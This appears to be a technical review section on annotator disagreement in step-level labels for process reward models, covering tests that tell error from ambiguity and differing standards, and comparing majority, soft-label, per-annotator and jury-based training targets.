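The differences in these studies concern epistemic standards, or what a person requires before treating a conclusion as justified or understood. Dawkins and Weber (2017) call some of these requirements "values", meaning the features that mathematicians believe are necessary or desirable in producing mathematical knowledge. Clarke-Doane's *Proof and Agreement in Mathematics* contrasts two such ideals, a proof that shows why a claim must be true and a proof that a computer could check without using the meanings of the symbols. A reader who wants insight could rank two proofs in the opposite order from a reader who wants every inference checked.

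In everyday speech, a conflict of values is about something else, such as what people may risk or what they may do to one another. Suppose that a model is reasoning about a patient and writes, "The chance of a serious illness is 2%, so no scan is needed." Two physicians agree about the 2% and about what the scan can detect. They also agree that a scan is worthwhile when

p × (harm of a missed illness) > harm of a scan

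where p is the chance of illness. If one physician considers a missed illness 100 times as bad as the scan, a scan is worthwhile whenever p is above 1%, so the step is unacceptable. The other considers it only 20 times as bad, which puts the threshold at 5% and makes the step acceptable. A more rigorous argument would not bring them together, because they disagree about how much risk the patient should bear.

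Annotators can also hold different standards for steps in moral and legal reasoning. Two annotators can agree that a lie would spare someone pain but disagree about whether this justifies the lie. Lawyers who agree about a statute's wording and purpose can disagree about which should prevail when they conflict. More justification may help an annotator understand such a step, but the annotator may still find it unacceptable.

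A developer has more freedom to choose an epistemic standard than to settle a conflict of values. The developer can require more explanation from a tutoring system than from a tool for checking calculations, and a reader who wants a missing reason can ask for it. But a decision about how much risk a patient should bear affects the patient, who may never see the reasoning or have a say in the label.

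There is no direct evidence that conflicts of this kind cause disagreement about mathematical steps. The main step-label datasets record where annotators found errors, but not which risks they thought were worth taking, and the surveys of mathematicians covered validity, persuasiveness and other qualities of proofs. Such conflicts are more likely in medical labels, but MedPRMBench's agreement figure does not separate them from plain errors. Surveys about proofs also cannot provide an estimate for moral or legal reasoning.

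Mathematical annotators may nonetheless face a small version of the physicians' problem when they are unsure. Suppose two annotators are each 90% confident that a step is correct. One passes it because she thinks passing a bad step and rejecting a good one are equally harmful. The other rejects it because he worries that a model will learn from bad steps. Rejecting is the better choice if passing a bad step is more than nine times as harmful as rejecting a good one. Their labels differ even though they agree about the mathematics and about how likely the step is to be wrong.

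## Telling error, ambiguity and different standards apart

An annotator may label a step "incorrect" because they misread it, understood the instructions differently or wanted more justification. The label is the same in each case, so identifying the reason requires information beyond the first round of labels. The results of six tests should differ depending on which explanation is correct.

| Test | Annotator error | Unclear question | Different standards |
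|---|---|---|---|
| The same person labels the step again | The label often changes | The label can change with the person's reading of the question | The label stays the same |
| The annotator sees the opposing reason | The annotator withdraws the label | The annotators find that they answered different questions | Both keep their labels |
| The project revises the guidelines | Disagreement remains | Disagreement falls | Labels may converge, but opinions don't |
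| Annotators judge each other's reasons | Authors reject their own reasons | The reasons address different questions | Authors stand by their reasons |
| The project looks for clusters | Dissent is scattered or comes from careless people | Dissent follows how people read the instructions | The same people dissent on the same kinds of step |
| Someone formalises the step | A false step fails | The formaliser has to choose what the step claims | The dispute remains |

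The studies below that ran the first five tests used material other than reasoning steps, such as sentence pairs, online comments and myths. Their percentages are therefore a poor guide to reasoning steps, but a project could reuse their designs. The studies also show how each test can mislead.

### Asking the same person again

Suppose two annotators share a standard and each mislabels 10% of steps at random. With two possible labels, they will agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of steps. If one of them later relabels the same steps, making new random errors at the same rate, the old and new labels will also match on 82%. When annotators agree with themselves more often than with each other, some stable difference between them must account for the gap.

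In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had 16 crowdworkers label 200 disputed items from four language tasks, then label them again two weeks later. On average, the crowdworkers agreed with each other 66.7% of the time and with themselves 74.2% of the time, so they contradicted themselves about three-quarters as often as each other. The gap between the two agreement rates was only 6 points for offensive language, where personal standards might seem most important, and 14 points for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

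The researchers had hoped that low self-agreement would identify ambiguous items and high self-agreement would identify subjective ones. To test this, two colleagues sorted the items into ambiguous, subjective and straightforward. The colleagues barely agreed on some tasks (kappa ranged from 0.02 to 0.47), and their final categories did not predict either kind of agreement. The study was small, but its results don't support using repeated labels alone to tell an unclear question from a difference in standards.

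A person can read a vague question differently on different days. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) describes an expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions, such as "contact" or "exchange". The expert repeated the work twice for each myth, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Kappa between the expert's readings was 0.47 to 0.73 for where segments began, but only 0.17 to 0.29 for their functions. Unfamiliarity with the scheme can't explain this disagreement, because the expert had written it, but the scheme named the functions without defining them. In two of the myths, the expert often began the same function one stretch of text earlier or later. A step annotator who moves the first error from step 4 to step 5 on a second reading may be doing something similar, but a study of one reader of ancient myths is weak evidence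 for that.

Self-agreement can be very high when the question is narrow. Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, used a fixed list of words to classify 60 sentences twice, at least three days apart, and the two rounds agreed with a kappa of 0.93. The annotator in *Correction as Annotation* (2026), a study of medieval Latin syntax, repeated earlier decisions 99% to 100% of the time. The paper treats those figures as an upper bound, because they come from stock phrases that recur in the texts.

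A changed label can also be an improvement. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), experts and non-experts labelled social influence in texts before and after a long annotation project. Their self-agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha (which corrects for chance, as kappa does), averaged 0.51 for experts and 0.39 for non-experts. The paper points out that perfect self-agreement would have meant that nobody had learned anything.

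Repeating a question detects slips, but a stable label doesn't prove that the annotator has a standard, because a misconception can also produce the same label each time. Some IMProofBench graders rejected valid proofs because they didn't know a cited result, and they would probably have rejected the same proofs again two weeks later.

### Showing the opposing reason

A grader who learns that the cited result exists has a reason to withdraw the label. By contrast, most of the mathematicians who had accepted the disputed calculus proof still accepted it after reading an objection. This test works only if people feel free to keep their labels.

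*Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) describes a procedure that reduces the pressure to conform. Groups of three crowdworkers, one of whom disagreed with the other two, discussed under pseudonyms whether a text was sarcastic or whether it stated a particular relation. After two rounds of written discussion, each person chose one of the original labels or "irresolvable" without seeing the others' final choices. Participants also said why they thought they had disagreed, choosing from reasons such as a fuzzy definition, missing context or personal taste.

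Whether a group resolved a case depended partly on why its members disagreed, as the test requires, but also on how much and how well they discussed it. A mistake can therefore remain after a poor discussion and be taken for a difference in standards. A project that labels steps could reduce this risk by asking annotators to restate the objection to their label before they keep it, since someone who can't restate it may not have understood it.

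### Revising the guidelines

If annotators disagree because the instructions are unclear, clearer instructions should reduce the disagreement. In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026) took unusual care to make the instructions clear for seven datasets of texts and images. Ten professional annotators first labelled about 50 items from each dataset. The researchers collected the annotators' questions, gave everyone the same answers and revised the guidelines. Five of the ten then independently labelled each of 1,500 items per dataset.

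Agreement still varied widely. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was above 0.8 for three datasets and between 0.39 and 0.59 for the other four. It was highest for sorting texts into 31 billing categories and lowest for a medical privacy question with only two possible answers. With two answers, a kappa of 0.39 means two annotators disagree on up to 31% of items.

Ke and colleagues say that their process ensures the remaining disagreement reflects genuine difficulty and not inconsistent readings of the rules. This claim is too strong, because a gap in the guidelines that affects one item in 100 has a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of not appearing in a pilot of 50. They also report agreement only after the revision, so readers can't tell how much disagreement the new guidelines removed.

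In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) asked people to rate the similarity of word pairs and the toxicity of online comments, and measured each person's uncertainty separately from the disagreement between people. On the most disputed tenth of items, guidelines developed through group discussion reduced disagreement by 22.2% for word pairs and 11.2% for comments. Adding context reduced people's uncertainty about the most ambiguous items, but adding it to every item increased disagreement by 2% to 4%.

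A difference in standards can look like an unclear question, because annotators can follow a rule they disagree with. A project can check for this by asking annotators, separately from the labelling, which rule they would have chosen.

### Collecting reasons and judging them

A better-developed test asks annotators to explain their labels and later to judge the explanations. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, used it on natural language inference, in which annotators read a premise and decide whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, is true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). This resembles judging whether a step follows from earlier ones, but the sentences are everyday English and the inferences are loose. The procedure had two rounds:

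1. Four annotators labelled 500 items. They could give an item more than one label, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each. This produced 1,933 pairs of a label and an explanation.
2. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the pairs for each item, without names and including their own. They judged whether each explanation made sense for its label, which gave 7,732 judgments.

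Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if none of the annotators who gave it still accept their own explanation for it. If at least one of them does, the label counts as legitimate variation.

In one item, the premise is that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose neutral because the premise gives no maximum price, and all four later accepted their explanations. Another chose entailment, but all four, including that annotator, later rejected the explanation for it. The fourth chose contradiction because the premise gives the price as 5 or 6 cents, not $5. This annotator also later rejected their own explanation, although two of the other three accepted it. Both the entailment and contradiction labels count as errors.

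Annotators stood by 88.6% of their own explanations. Counting each label once per item, the first round produced 878 labels, of which 129, or 14.7%, were errors. Alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when the researchers removed the explanations that the annotators who wrote them no longer accepted. It reached 0.69 when the researchers instead kept only explanations that at least two of the other three annotators accepted, but that rise is partly automatic, since this filter removes the labels that most of the other annotators reject. Even after annotators withdrew their errors, items averaged 1.5 labels each, so a good deal of the disagreement was not error by this definition.

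The definition depends on people recognising their own mistakes. Colleagues rejected 118 explanations for neutral labels, but the annotators who wrote them still accepted 92. Some of these annotators may have had a defensible minority view and others may have been stubbornly wrong, but the procedure treats them alike. It also combines two of the other tests, because annotators returned after a delay and saw opposing reasons at the same time. An annotator who withdrew a label could have noticed a slip or been persuaded by a colleague's explanation.

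Annotators' judgments help predict which labels their fellow annotators will withdraw. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked all 878 labels from most to least suspicious and scored each ranking by average precision, which is 100 if every error comes first and 14.7 for a random order. The score was 32.5 when they ranked labels by how many of 100 crowdworkers had chosen them, 40.8 by how many of the four annotators had chosen them, and 46.5 by fellow annotators' approval of the explanations. Most of the improvement over the crowd therefore came from using a few trained annotators, and the rest from having them judge explanations.

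Annotators' reasons can also show that a question was unclear. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) reports that annotators often disagreed because they were judging different parts of what a sentence said. In about 13% of the data, annotators gave the same label but had understood the text differently. Similarly, two annotators could both reject a reasoning step, one because of its arithmetic and the other because it lacks a justification, and no agreement figure would show the difference.

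In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) examined 1,749 statements from fact-checking data that earlier annotators had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. They selected 344 for which an AI model disagreed with the human label and three AI judges approved the model's reasoning. Two people then read the reasoning for each statement and recorded whether it was right and whether anything was debatable.

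| Verdict | Statements | Share of those inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 159 | 46% |
| Mislabelled by the original annotators | 117 | 34% |
| Mistake by the AI model | 68 | 20% |

The inspectors initially agreed on only 52.4% of the statements, and the team had to review 171 cases again. The shares describe only suspicious labels, not disagreement in general. The inspectors may also have found the models' written arguments persuasive.

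Some of the ambiguous cases closely resemble disputes about steps. About 10% of them involved numerical precision, such as whether 1000.3 supports a claim of 1000, which is similar to the rounding in the cookie problem. In another 20%, the reader had to supply knowledge that the document left out, as a reader of a terse solution has to supply a reason. But Seo and colleagues called a case ambiguous whenever the inspectors still disagreed or saw something debatable, so the category includes both cases where the question was unclear and cases where the inspectors applied different standards.

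### Looking for clusters

A strict annotator and a careless one can both flag many steps that their colleagues pass. The strict annotator's flags will tend to fall on correct steps that are stated without justification, while the careless annotator's will tend to be scattered.

Identifying the annotator responsible for a disagreement does not explain why it happened. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new annotator joined in the third round, and agreement on whether a text was stigmatising fell to 39%. The newcomer's agreement with the two returning annotators was barely above chance (0.08 and 0.11 on a chance-corrected scale). The newcomer may have been careless, used a different standard, or had less practice with the guidelines, which the team was revising as it discussed disputed cases.

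Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, fitted a statistical model to the second-round judgments from VariErr NLI. If p is the probability that a judge accepts an author's label, the model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = average + author effect + judge effect + item effect + effect of that author–judge pair

Acceptance varied most between judges (standard deviation 1.08) and items (0.97), less between pairs (0.48) and least between authors (0.13). A typical judge accepted a typical label about 91% of the time. Under the model, a judge one standard deviation stricter would accept it 76% of the time, and one standard deviation more lenient, 97%.

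Chew and colleagues conclude that stable differences between people describe this dataset better than a single truth with noise around it. The judges clearly differed in strictness, but there were only four of them and items varied almost as much, so the results look more like a mixture. Chew and colleagues also warn that two people may agree consistently because they share a shortcut or learned from the same examples, and that a cluster of specialists may simply know more than a cluster of novices.

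Dissent can also cluster by item. Choi tested whether this might be because words such as "not", "every" and "most", which change which inferences are valid, lead annotators to make logical mistakes. Choi used a program to find these words in 3,113 pairs of sentences, each labeled by 100 people. The resulting four classes of sentence explained only 3.3% to 3.6% of the variation in disagreement from item to item, and a larger set of 20 features explained 5%. Of the items with such words, 40% had a VariErr error, compared with 33% of the items without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

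These items came from a pool that the original annotators had already found difficult, and the program was fairly crude. The result also seems unlikely to carry over to proofs. A casual reader can often judge an everyday sentence without tracking "every" carefully, but swapping "for every" and "there is" in a proof can make a true step false.

### Formalising the step

Unlike opinions about toxicity or sarcasm, a mathematical step can also be translated into the language of a proof checker such as Lean, which accepts a proof only if every inference follows from fixed logical rules. The translated step is true if Lean accepts a proof of it, and false if Lean accepts a proof of its negation. A failed attempt doesn't show whether the step is true, because the person or program writing the proof may not have found one that exists.

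The translation itself requires a decision. The claim that the last digits of powers of 7 repeat in a cycle of four could become either of these statements:

- For every positive whole number n, 7ⁿ⁺⁴ and 7ⁿ end in the same digit.
- Every sequence of digits that begins 7, 9, 3, 1 repeats every four terms.

Lean can verify the first statement, that the last digits of the powers of 7 repeat every four terms, because 7ⁿ⁺⁴ − 7ⁿ = 7ⁿ × (7⁴ − 1) = 7ⁿ × 2400, which is a multiple of 10. The second, that any sequence beginning 7, 9, 3, 1 must keep repeating those digits, is false, since the sequence could continue with 1 forever. The first is enough to show that the step's claim is true, but the second would have to hold for the claim to follow from the four digits alone. An annotator who fails the step for lack of justification is judging it by the second statement, and Lean cannot determine which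 standard the label should use.

The proof of the first statement also contains the factor 2400, which is missing from the model's solution. The formal proof shows that the claim is true by supplying the missing justification that was in dispute. It does not show that the model's version was acceptable, or that the model had that justification.

Philosophers disagree about how closely ordinary proofs correspond to formal ones. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, argue that a proof can be formally correct without doing what mathematicians need from it, and can be valuable without being formally correct. The limit on this test doesn't depend on their argument, since they report that even Jeremy Avigad, a prominent defender of a close correspondence, thinks that producing a formal proof may involve filling gaps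 and correcting errors.

Formalisation is still the best of the six tests for disputes about truth. It can also show how much a solution left out, since the person formalising it can count the lines they had to add. Annotators would then have to decide how many missing lines are too many.

### One disputed step, as an illustration

In this invented example, a model has to prove that 7²⁰²⁶ ends in 9. It lists four digits and then writes, "So the last digits repeat in a cycle of four." Ruth passes the step and Paul fails it.

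Repeating a label on one step would be weak evidence, so the project mixes the step with 19 others that are true but given without a reason. Both annotators label all 20 steps twice, two months apart. Ruth gives the same label both times to 19 steps and Paul to 18, but in the first round they agree with each other on only 6. Random slips would not produce that pattern, although one of the annotators could still have a fixed misconception.

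The project then shows Ruth and Paul each other's reasons. Ruth says she had noticed the gap but that any reader can fill it. Paul agrees, but says the solution should have filled it. Both keep their labels. Paul adds that he took "correct" to mean "proved", so the question was also unclear.

New guidelines tell annotators to pass a true step if a reader could supply the reason in one sentence. Both annotators now pass the step, but when the project asks which rule they would have written, Paul says he would have required the step to include that sentence. A project that looked only at the labels would wrongly conclude that the wording had been the whole problem.

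A month later, Ruth and Paul join two colleagues in judging the explanations they wrote in the first round. Ruth and Paul each still accept their own, so neither label is an error by the definition in VariErr NLI. One colleague rejects Paul's explanation as too strict for a step this simple.

The project looks for clusters in the labels that 12 annotators gave before the guidelines changed. All five who have marked Olympiad papers failed the step, and six of the other seven passed it. The Olympiad markers are just as accurate as the rest on steps with plain arithmetic errors, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the split. They may have thought about proof and reached a stricter standard, or may be applying an old marking scheme out of habit.

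Finally, a colleague proves the claim about the cycle in Lean. This would have refuted Paul if he had called the claim false, but he objected that the model's solution gave no reason for it, and the solution still gives none.

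## Training on one label or on the spread of judgments

Before the guidelines changed, six of the 12 annotators in that example passed the claim about the cycle and six failed it. The step therefore has no majority label, and with one more Olympiad marker on the team, that label would probably have been "incorrect". A project that trains on the spread of judgments can instead teach its PRM to score the step at 0.5.

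### The perspectivist case

Researchers who want to keep the spread often call their view perspectivism. They hold that differing annotations can all be legitimate and that datasets and models should preserve them. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all hold. Plank separates variation from errors, such as those caused by inattention, and accepts that a single answer makes sense when people largely agree, as on whether an image contains a bird. But people who do their best still differ over whether a comment is toxic, and a majority label discards the information in their answers. Aroyo and Welty, whom Plank cites, likewise treat annotations as a range of reasonable interpretations.

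Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, extend the argument to subjects that people usually consider objective. They cite a kappa of 0.25 for grading ovarian cancer slides, and object that majority labels present the opinion of the largest group as fact. They also distinguish weak perspectivism, which collects several judgments of each item but may still reduce them to one label, from strong perspectivism, which keeps them all during training or testing.

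By that definition, ProcessBench is weakly perspectivist, since it reduces the judgments of up to five experts to one label. Basile and colleagues recommend at least 12 annotators when there are two possible labels, so that a majority can be statistically significant. With 12 annotators, the split must be at least 10 to 2 to pass the usual 5% test, and five annotators can't pass it even if they all agree.

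The perspectivist argument applies better to judgments of whether a step is acceptable than to judgments of whether it is correct. Annotators can disagree even when a question has only one legitimate answer. The experts who annotated ProcessBench often disagreed about where the first error was, and in many of those cases some of them had probably missed it.

### The case for one label

If a step is either right or wrong, the purpose of collecting several votes is to find out which. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, a 2026 paper on collective control of AI, calls this epistemic voting, in which a true answer is assumed to exist and the voting rule is meant to recover it. Keeping the spread of judgments would then preserve mistakes that a vote could have removed.

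In the earlier example of three annotators who make independent mistakes, the share of annotators who pass a step differs from the truth (1 for a good step, 0 for a wrong one) by 0.075 on average. The majority label differs from the truth by only 0.028 on average.

The share of annotators who accept a step is also hard to interpret when the step is false. If 30% accept a wrong sum, that number measures how easily people miss the error, not how correct the sum is. A PRM trained on the share would therefore score hard-to-spot errors higher than obvious ones. A majority label has a cruder version of this problem, because it marks an error that 60% of annotators miss as fully correct.

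For questions of fact, a better target is the Dawid-Skene model's estimate of the probability that the step is correct, given the votes. In the example, a step that one of three annotators flags is 87% likely to be correct, although only 67% of them passed it. Because this probability expresses doubt about a fact, it would be the wrong target for the claim about the cycle, where Ruth and Paul agree on the facts.

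A project that asks annotators separate questions about each step can choose a different training target for each question. It could train on one checked label for whether a step is true, and on the share of annotators who think the step is justified well enough.

### Soft labels and their loss

The simplest way to keep the spread is to train on soft labels, which give each possible label a probability, such as the share of annotators who chose it. If pₖ is the share who chose label k and qₖ is the probability that the model gives it, the usual training loss is the cross-entropy

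H(p, q) = −∑ₖ pₖ log qₖ = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

The term H(p) measures how spread out the annotators' votes are, and training can't change it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q), measures how far the model's probabilities are from the share of votes each label received. It is zero when the two match, so the loss is lowest when the model reproduces the spread.

Suppose 70% of annotators pass a step. A PRM that scores it 0.70 has a loss of 0.61, and one that scores it 0.99 has a loss of 1.39. If the project replaces the votes with the majority label, the losses become 0.36 and 0.01, so training pushes the score towards 1. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, argue that when annotators legitimately disagree, a model should learn the spread of their judgments rather than treat it as a noisy estimate of something else. This argument depends largely on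 the disagreement being legitimate, because the loss treats a slip the same as a considered objection.

### What one annotator per step already teaches

Most steps in the training sets have a label from only one person, so it may seem that there is no spread to keep. But if the project assigns annotators at random, a PRM trained with log loss on those single labels is already learning the expected share of approval. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, give the short proof. If y is the label of one randomly drawn annotator, the average loss over possible draws is

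E[−log q_y] = −∑ₖ pₖ log qₖ

The right-hand side is the soft-label loss. Individual labels don't have to be fractions, because the model trains on many similar steps and learns from how often each label occurs.

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 steps that each make a true claim without giving a reason. A PRM can't tell these steps apart, and 70% of the annotator pool would label any given one "correct". The table shows what share of the training labels would be "correct" under different policies if each step gets its own random annotators.

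| How the project labels each step | Share of kept labels that are "correct" |
|---|---|
| One annotator | 70% |
| Majority of three | 78% |
| Majority of five | 84% |
| Three annotators, keeping only unanimous steps | 93% |

When seven in ten annotators would mark a kind of step correct, majority voting exaggerates that approval, and discarding disputed steps exaggerates it more. With very large panels, almost every majority label for such steps would be "correct", and the process reward model (PRM) could not learn that three in ten annotators object. Adding votes to improve labels can therefore remove information that single labels contained.

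Random assignment of annotators to problems is essential. If the strictest annotators get the hardest problems, the PRM will associate their strictness with those problems. The share also reflects only the judgments of annotators who remain after screening, including their mistakes.

Another limit is that a large model can memorise individual labels. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh tested this on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs, each sorted into one of ten categories by about 50 people. They trained an image classifier for 200 passes through the training images and measured its log loss (lower is better) against people's votes on other images.

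| Training labels | Log loss |
|---|---|
| Share of votes | 0.510 |
| One vote, drawn again for every pass | 0.505 |
| One vote, kept for 5 passes | 0.546 |
| One vote, kept for 10 passes | 0.605 |
| One vote, kept for 50 passes | 0.669 |
| Majority label | 0.728 |

Training on one drawn vote at a time worked as well as training on the vote shares, as the proof predicts, but results got worse the longer each vote stayed fixed. A step labelled by only one person is the extreme case, because its label never changes. A PRM trained for only one or two passes through its data has less opportunity to memorise labels, but we can't tell how much less from an image classifier trained for 200 passes.

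The same experiment suggests that training on the spread of judgments can help even with few annotators per item. With only five votes per image, soft labels gave a loss of 0.586 and drawing the votes one at a time gave about 0.56, both well below the 0.728 that majority labels gave with all the votes available. A small panel does estimate the distribution poorly. If 70% of the pool would pass a step, the share who pass it in a panel of three is typically off by about 0.26, compared with 0.05 in a panel of 100. But these errors go in both directions and partly cancel across similar steps.

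A project with a budget for 5,000 labels can therefore teach a PRM about the spread of judgments by collecting one vote on each of 5,000 steps. This may work at least as well as collecting five votes on each of 1,000 steps, and it trains the model on more mathematics. The project still needs repeated votes on some steps to measure agreement and to test what the PRM has learned.

### A separate output for each annotator

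A soft label shows what share of annotators reject a step, but not which ones. If 30% of annotators reject one step because it gives no reason and a different 30% reject another because it is clumsy, both steps get the same soft label.

In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) trained a language model with a separate output for each annotator. Every annotator's labels help train the shared layers that process the text, while each output learns how one annotator judges. The loss for an item includes only the annotators who labelled it. For a new item, the model predicts every annotator's label, and a vote can then combine these predictions.

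They give a good reason to expect this to help. Suppose different people label two posts that contain the same phrase. The majority may find the phrase offensive in one post and harmless in the other, even if every annotator is consistent. The labels then contradict each other, and the model has no information showing that the panels differed. Step labels have the same problem when a strict annotator labels one solution and a lenient annotator labels the next.

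The main test used 27,665 social media posts that 18 annotators had labelled for hate speech, with about three labels per post. The score was F1, which combines the share of hateful posts that the model finds with the share of its flags that are correct. The model with separate outputs scored 59.5 and one trained on majority labels scored 57.3, where both had to predict the majority label. The model with separate outputs took 22.3 minutes to train, compared with 20.5 for the majority-label model. Training 18 separate models took 158.4 minutes and reached only 53.5, since each was trained on only one person's labels.

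On a second dataset, with 82 annotators and six emotions, the model with separate outputs did better on two emotions and worse on four. Some annotators had contributed very few labels. With only the 53 who had contributed more than 1,000 labels, the model did better on four emotions, but the ranges of scores still overlapped.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators who tend to agree and models each group, a compromise between training on the majority label and training one model per annotator. On several subjective language tasks, this did better than either. It might suit step labels, where a project could have too few labels from each person to model them individually but enough to tell strict annotators from lenient ones.

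### Choosing a jury

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) let the person who uses the model decide whose judgments count. Their data consisted of 107,620 comments that 17,280 people had rated for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 4, with five ratings per comment. The method works as follows:

1. A model learns to predict each annotator's rating from the text, the annotator's identity and the groups the annotator belongs to.
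2. The user describes a jury, for example six men and six women.
3. The program draws many juries that fit the description from the annotators in the dataset.
4. It predicts every juror's rating of the new comment, averages the ratings within each jury and returns the median of those averages.

The program also shows how results varied across juries, so the user can see whether the verdict depends on which jurors the program happened to draw.

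When 18 moderators of online communities designed juries, they included 2.9 times as many non-white jurors as the original dataset implied, and the new juries changed 14% of the classifications. The jury learning model's predictions for individual jurors were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier. This comparison favors jury learning because the standard classifier predicts one rating for everybody. Jury learning also had a lower error on the fairer test of predicting the average rating, at 0.27 compared with 0.41.

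For reasoning steps, the developer of a tutoring system could choose a jury of teachers, and the developer of a research tool could choose people who referee papers. The dataset would have to record which annotators have taught or refereed papers.

Jury learning still produces a single verdict, so someone has to choose between standards. The method makes that choice visible and postpones it until someone uses the model. Gordon and colleagues say explicitly that the practitioner is responsible for making it. The verdict is also a prediction of what people would say, and the people it represents may never see it.

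### Comparisons with majority training

Singh and colleagues trained small classifiers on majority labels and on soft labels, keeping the rest of the procedure the same. In *Perspectives in Play*, Muscato, Passaro and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with larger language models on four tasks where opinions differ. The table gives their results for RoBERTa, one of the two models they tested, alongside the hate-speech result from 2021. All scores measure how well a model predicts the majority label.

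| Study and task | Measure | Majority training | Training on the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, inference between sentences | Accuracy | 51.8 | 55.3 |
| Singh and colleagues, politeness | Accuracy | 52.0 | 52.0 |
| Singh and colleagues, ambiguous photographs | Accuracy | 78.5 | 78.1 |
| Muscato and colleagues, hate speech | Macro-F1 | 48.6 | 72.3 |
| Muscato and colleagues, abusive language | Macro-F1 | 61.2 | 49.0 |
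| Muscato and colleagues, irony | Macro-F1 | 66.8 | 69.4 |
| Muscato and colleagues, stance on controversial topics | Macro-F1 | 45.6 | 61.1 |
| Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues, hate speech | F1 | 57.3 | 59.5 |

The largest gain is the least informative because the majority-trained baseline had barely learned to flag anything. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the classes, so a model that called every post harmless would still score about 48 on that hate-speech data. On the abusive-language data, macro-F1 fell by 12 points while accuracy rose from 83.0% to 85.1%, which doesn't seem possible if both models were tested on the same labels. The remaining results range from no difference to a substantial gain on stance.

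Plank points out that scoring against the majority label, as most papers do, can hide what a model has learned about the spread of judgments. If the majority passed a step, a model that gives it a 0.51 probability of being correct gets the same score as one that gives it 0.99. This scoring also favours majority training, which targets the same label, so it is somewhat impressive that training on the spread usually does as well or better.

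Scoring against the spread has the opposite bias, in favor of models trained on the spread. Singh and colleagues measured KL divergence from people's votes, which is the part of the soft-label loss that training reduces. Soft labels lowered it on all three datasets, by 13%, 16% and 32%. The paper gives 32% as the average, but its figures average about 20%. Muscato and colleagues also found that soft-label models came closer to the human spread in all eight comparisons. These results show that the training worked, but not that anyone would make better decisions with the model. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) also distinguishes matching people's probabilities from making good decisions.

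Soft labels may seem to improve accuracy partly because collecting new votes also corrects mistakes in the original labels. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) separates the two effects by first replacing the original label with the new majority label, and then replacing that with the full spread of votes. On ambiguous images, the second change added another 4.0 to 7.1 points of accuracy. The benefit was smaller on clear images of digits, where there was little disagreement to learn from.

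LeWiDi, short for Learning with Disagreements, is a series of competitions for models that predict the spread of annotators' judgments. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third, in which 15 teams worked on sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and inference between sentences. One task was to predict the share of annotators who chose each label, and the other was to predict what each annotator chose. The three best teams overall predicted each annotator's choice first and calculated the shares from these predictions. Examples of an annotator's earlier labels greatly improved the winning team's predictions, while demographic details made almost no difference.

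Knowing the annotators helped most when there were few of them. On the inference data, which had four annotators, the best system's error rate for individual judgments was 12.4%, compared with 34.5% for always guessing the most common answer. On the irony data, which had 506 annotators, the corresponding error rates were 28.9% and 31.6%. Every annotator in the tests had also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show how well the systems would predict the judgments of new annotators.

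LeWiDi doesn't settle whether to train on the spread of judgments, because its organisers provided no model trained on majority labels for comparison. Its inference data, the first-round labels from VariErr NLI, also illustrate the objection that soft labels preserve mistakes. The second round showed that about one in seven of those labels were errors, so a system that predicted the first-round labels got credit for reproducing the mistakes.

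### Rollout labels measure something else

In papers about PRMs, "soft label" usually has nothing to do with people's votes. It refers to a rollout label, which comes from sampled continuations of the solution. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, define two versions. If K continuations start from a step and m of them reach the right answer, then

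soft rollout label = m / K

hard rollout label = 1 if m ≥ 1, and 0 otherwise

A soft rollout label measures a solver's chance of success from a step, while a soft label from annotators measures the share who approve the step. Either can be 0.75, and a PRM can train on both with the same loss, but the two can differ widely for the same step. The claim about the cycle can get a rollout label of 1.0 even though half the annotators failed it. A sound first step towards a very hard problem might get 0.1 even though every annotator would pass it. A wrong step can also get a high rollout label if the solver tends to correct the mistake.

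Xie and colleagues object that a step's correctness shouldn't depend on which model continues the solution. Hard rollout labels from seven solvers matched the human labels in a PRM800K test set on only 61% to 67% of steps. Vote shares also depend on who the annotators are. This dependence is reasonable for acceptability, because whether a step explains enough depends partly on its readers, but a solver's skill has no such connection with what the step says.

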